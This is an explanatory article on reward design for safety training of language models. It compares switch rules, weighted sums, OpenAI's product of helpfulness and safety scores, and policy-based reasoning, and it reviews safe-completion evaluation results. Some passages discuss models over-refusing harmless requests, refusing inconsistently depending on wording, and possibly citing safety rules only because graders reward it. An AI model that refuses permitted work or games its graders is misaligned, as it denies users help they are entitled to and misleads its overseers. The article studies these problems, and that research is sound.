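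Some recent developers have instead kept a single preference signal. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), one language model compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and its training data combine helpfulness, general preferences and safety. NVIDIA reused this mix from an earlier model, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains how the company built the safety part. The rejected response is an unsafe answer if the prompt is harmful and an unnecessary refusal if it is harmless. The developers therefore decide the trade-off between helpfulness and safety when they sort the prompts, rather than leaving it to annotators.

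### Four rules applied to the same scores

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5, multiplies the two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and use the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

To compare this with the other rules, suppose a model can reply to a request in three ways. A refusal with some general advice has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a safety of 1. A partial answer has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety of 0.9. A full answer has a helpfulness of 1, and its safety depends on the request. The table shows which reply is best under each rule, without the KL penalty.

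| Rule | Full answer's safety is 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, prompt treated as risky (Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1) | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Switch, prompt treated as ordinary (Llama 2) | Full | Full | Partial |
| Switch, prompt treated as ordinary (DeepSeek-R1) | Full | Full | Full |
| Weighted sum, safety counts a quarter as much as helpfulness | Full | Full | Full |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Full | Partial | Partial |
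| Weighted sum, safety counts five times as much | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Product | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Average safety of at least 0.8 | 50% full, 50% partial | 20% full, 80% partial | 12.5% full, 87.5% partial |

With a switch, the prompt's category matters more than the reply's quality, so one wrong tag can change the favoured reply from a refusal to a full answer. A safety model that preferred informative safe replies to bare refusals would reduce this effect, which may be one benefit of the helpfulness data that Meta mixed in.

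A weighted sum can rank any of the three replies first. When the full answer's safety is 0.4, the full answer scores highest if the weight on safety is below 0.8, the partial answer if it is between 0.8 and 4, and the refusal if it is above 4.

The product makes the same choices here as equal weights, but the two rules differ when a score is zero. If two responses are both completely unsafe but one is more competent, the sum gives that one more reward, so training can make harmful answers more competent. The product gives both zero. However, it also gives zero to a refusal with no helpfulness, so training doesn't favour that refusal over a harmful answer. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by counting indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer alternative, towards $h$.

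The product has no weight to tune, so a developer who wants a more cautious model has to change the scores. Cubing the safety score, for example, would make the partial answer rank first in all three columns.

Under the constraint, the model gives the dangerous full answer one time in eight even when that answer's safety is 0.1. This is the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues describe. If every individual reply had to score at least 0.8 for safety, the model would choose the partial answer in each column.

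### The safe-completion experiment

Yuan and colleagues designed safe-completion training to replace training that teaches a model to comply or refuse based on the apparent intent of the request. They illustrate the problem with the earlier approach using two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the slightly more suspicious one.

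In the new method, the model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the product of the two scores as the reward. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour around whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm.

The controlled comparison was between two models similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other fine-tuning data. The second comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many ways besides their safety training.

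Automated graders scored four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They classified each prompt as benign, dual-use (possibly legitimate but open to misuse) or malicious, and each response as safe or unsafe. They then rated the helpfulness of the safe responses from 1 to 4. In a separate test, three to five people who were not shown OpenAI's policy compared the models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

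| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, responses rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair, judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, responses rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of responses that people rated clearly unsafe. The automated graders scored the model trained this way as safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests for illicit help, but Yuan and colleagues think the decline consisted mostly of less severe failures.

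The results on 620 biological-risk prompts were similar. The controlled models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Among the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking, 14.7 per cent posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of those from o3. The comparison with o3 is less reliable evidence about the training method, because GPT-5 was a more capable model overall.

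The evidence that safe-completion training reduces harm is therefore fairly good, especially because the human reviewers applied their own standards. The evidence on over-refusal is less direct. The automated graders found the largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point, on malicious prompts. On their scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so much of this gain could come from better refusals. On benign prompts, where over-refusal matters most, the gain was significant but small.

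The experiment also changed the example answers and the reward together, so it can't show whether multiplying the scores works better than adding them. Researchers could test that by changing only the formula that combines the scores. Yuan and colleagues present judging the response itself as the central change, but Safe RLHF's annotators also labelled the response in the context of the prompt. The result therefore supports a feature that the two approaches share.

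### Moving the trade-off into the model's reasoning

Developers can also train a model to weigh helpfulness against harm before it answers. OpenAI did this for o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, which uses written policies. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, developers add the relevant policy to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and discard examples that another model judges unsafe under the policy. They then train on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall and apply the policy.

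A constitution gives more general principles and leaves more to judgement. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method, a language model compares responses using such principles, and its choices help train a reward model. Mu and colleagues object that an instruction like "choose the response that is less harmful" lets the judging model decide what counts as harmful. They wanted more detailed control over which requests a model refuses and how. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic later trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet on preferences for responses that both complied with policy and were more helpful, without an explicit formula for combining the two.

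The main argument for this approach is that the right balance depends on context. A fixed weight gives a unit of harm the same importance in a medical question and a request for malware. A model that understands why a policy restricts certain details can leave those out and answer the rest, and it may apply the same reason to a request unlike any that annotators have seen. It can also explain its decision, whereas separate reward and cost models output only scores.

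However, o3's answers to the pyrotechnics requests show that reasoning about a policy doesn't guarantee consistent decisions. Its reasoning cited the policy when the request was worded suspiciously, but treated the neutrally worded request as an ordinary technical problem. When GPT-5 was given the neutral version, its reasoning addressed whether the answer would be too actionable. The difference may have come as much from the criteria in the policy as from the model's ability to reason.

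There is also some evidence against letting a judge choose the weights. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, compared weights that a language model chose for each case with one fixed set. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness changed by no more than a point. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate when they answer narrow questions, such as whether a response contains an apology, than when they rate a response against a long policy. Both results suggest that considering each case as a whole doesn't necessarily produce better decisions, though neither concerns the judgement of the model being trained.

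Separate scores are easier to audit than written reasoning because a developer can compare each score with human labels to find which is wrong. Written reasoning is easier to read, but it may not reveal what determined the answer. A model that cites a safety rule might be applying it, or it might have learned that graders give higher scores to answers that cite it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded or rewarded.

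Separate scores have less of an advantage in adjustment, because developers can rewrite a written policy just as they can change the weight on a score. A model that has memorised the old policy must then be retrained, as must one trained with the old weight. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a compromise in which the reward model takes a written safety configuration and a response as input and returns a numerical score. Developers can change the configuration without retraining the reward model, but they must still fine-tune the language model against the new scores.

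In practice, the two approaches work together. Safe-completion training teaches a model to reason about a policy and then rewards its answers with separate scores. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains a model to look up safety rules when it needs them, but still rewards it separately for being safe and for answering sensitive requests that the rules allow. The reasoning helps the model find a good answer, and developers use the scores to check whether it has.

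### What public documents leave open

OpenAI's published formula for GPT-5 isn't enough to reproduce the training. Yuan and colleagues print the instructions they gave to several of the automated graders, but not the full policies that the safety reward model applied. Two developers could use the same formula and get very different models if one scored a partial answer 0.9 for safety and the other scored it 0.3. In the example above, the second developer's model would favour the refusal over the partial answer.

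Inferring a training method from a model's behaviour is harder still. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Any of the four rules could produce such an improvement with better data or a more capable model. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent, and credits "new training techniques for model robustness". That could mean a new reward, new prompts or something else.

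OpenAI also uses safety classifiers and monitoring alongside the model, so a blocked request doesn't necessarily reflect what the model learned in training. To compare current systems properly, outside researchers would need each developer's policy, its scores for a common set of responses, and the rule that turned those scores into a reward.
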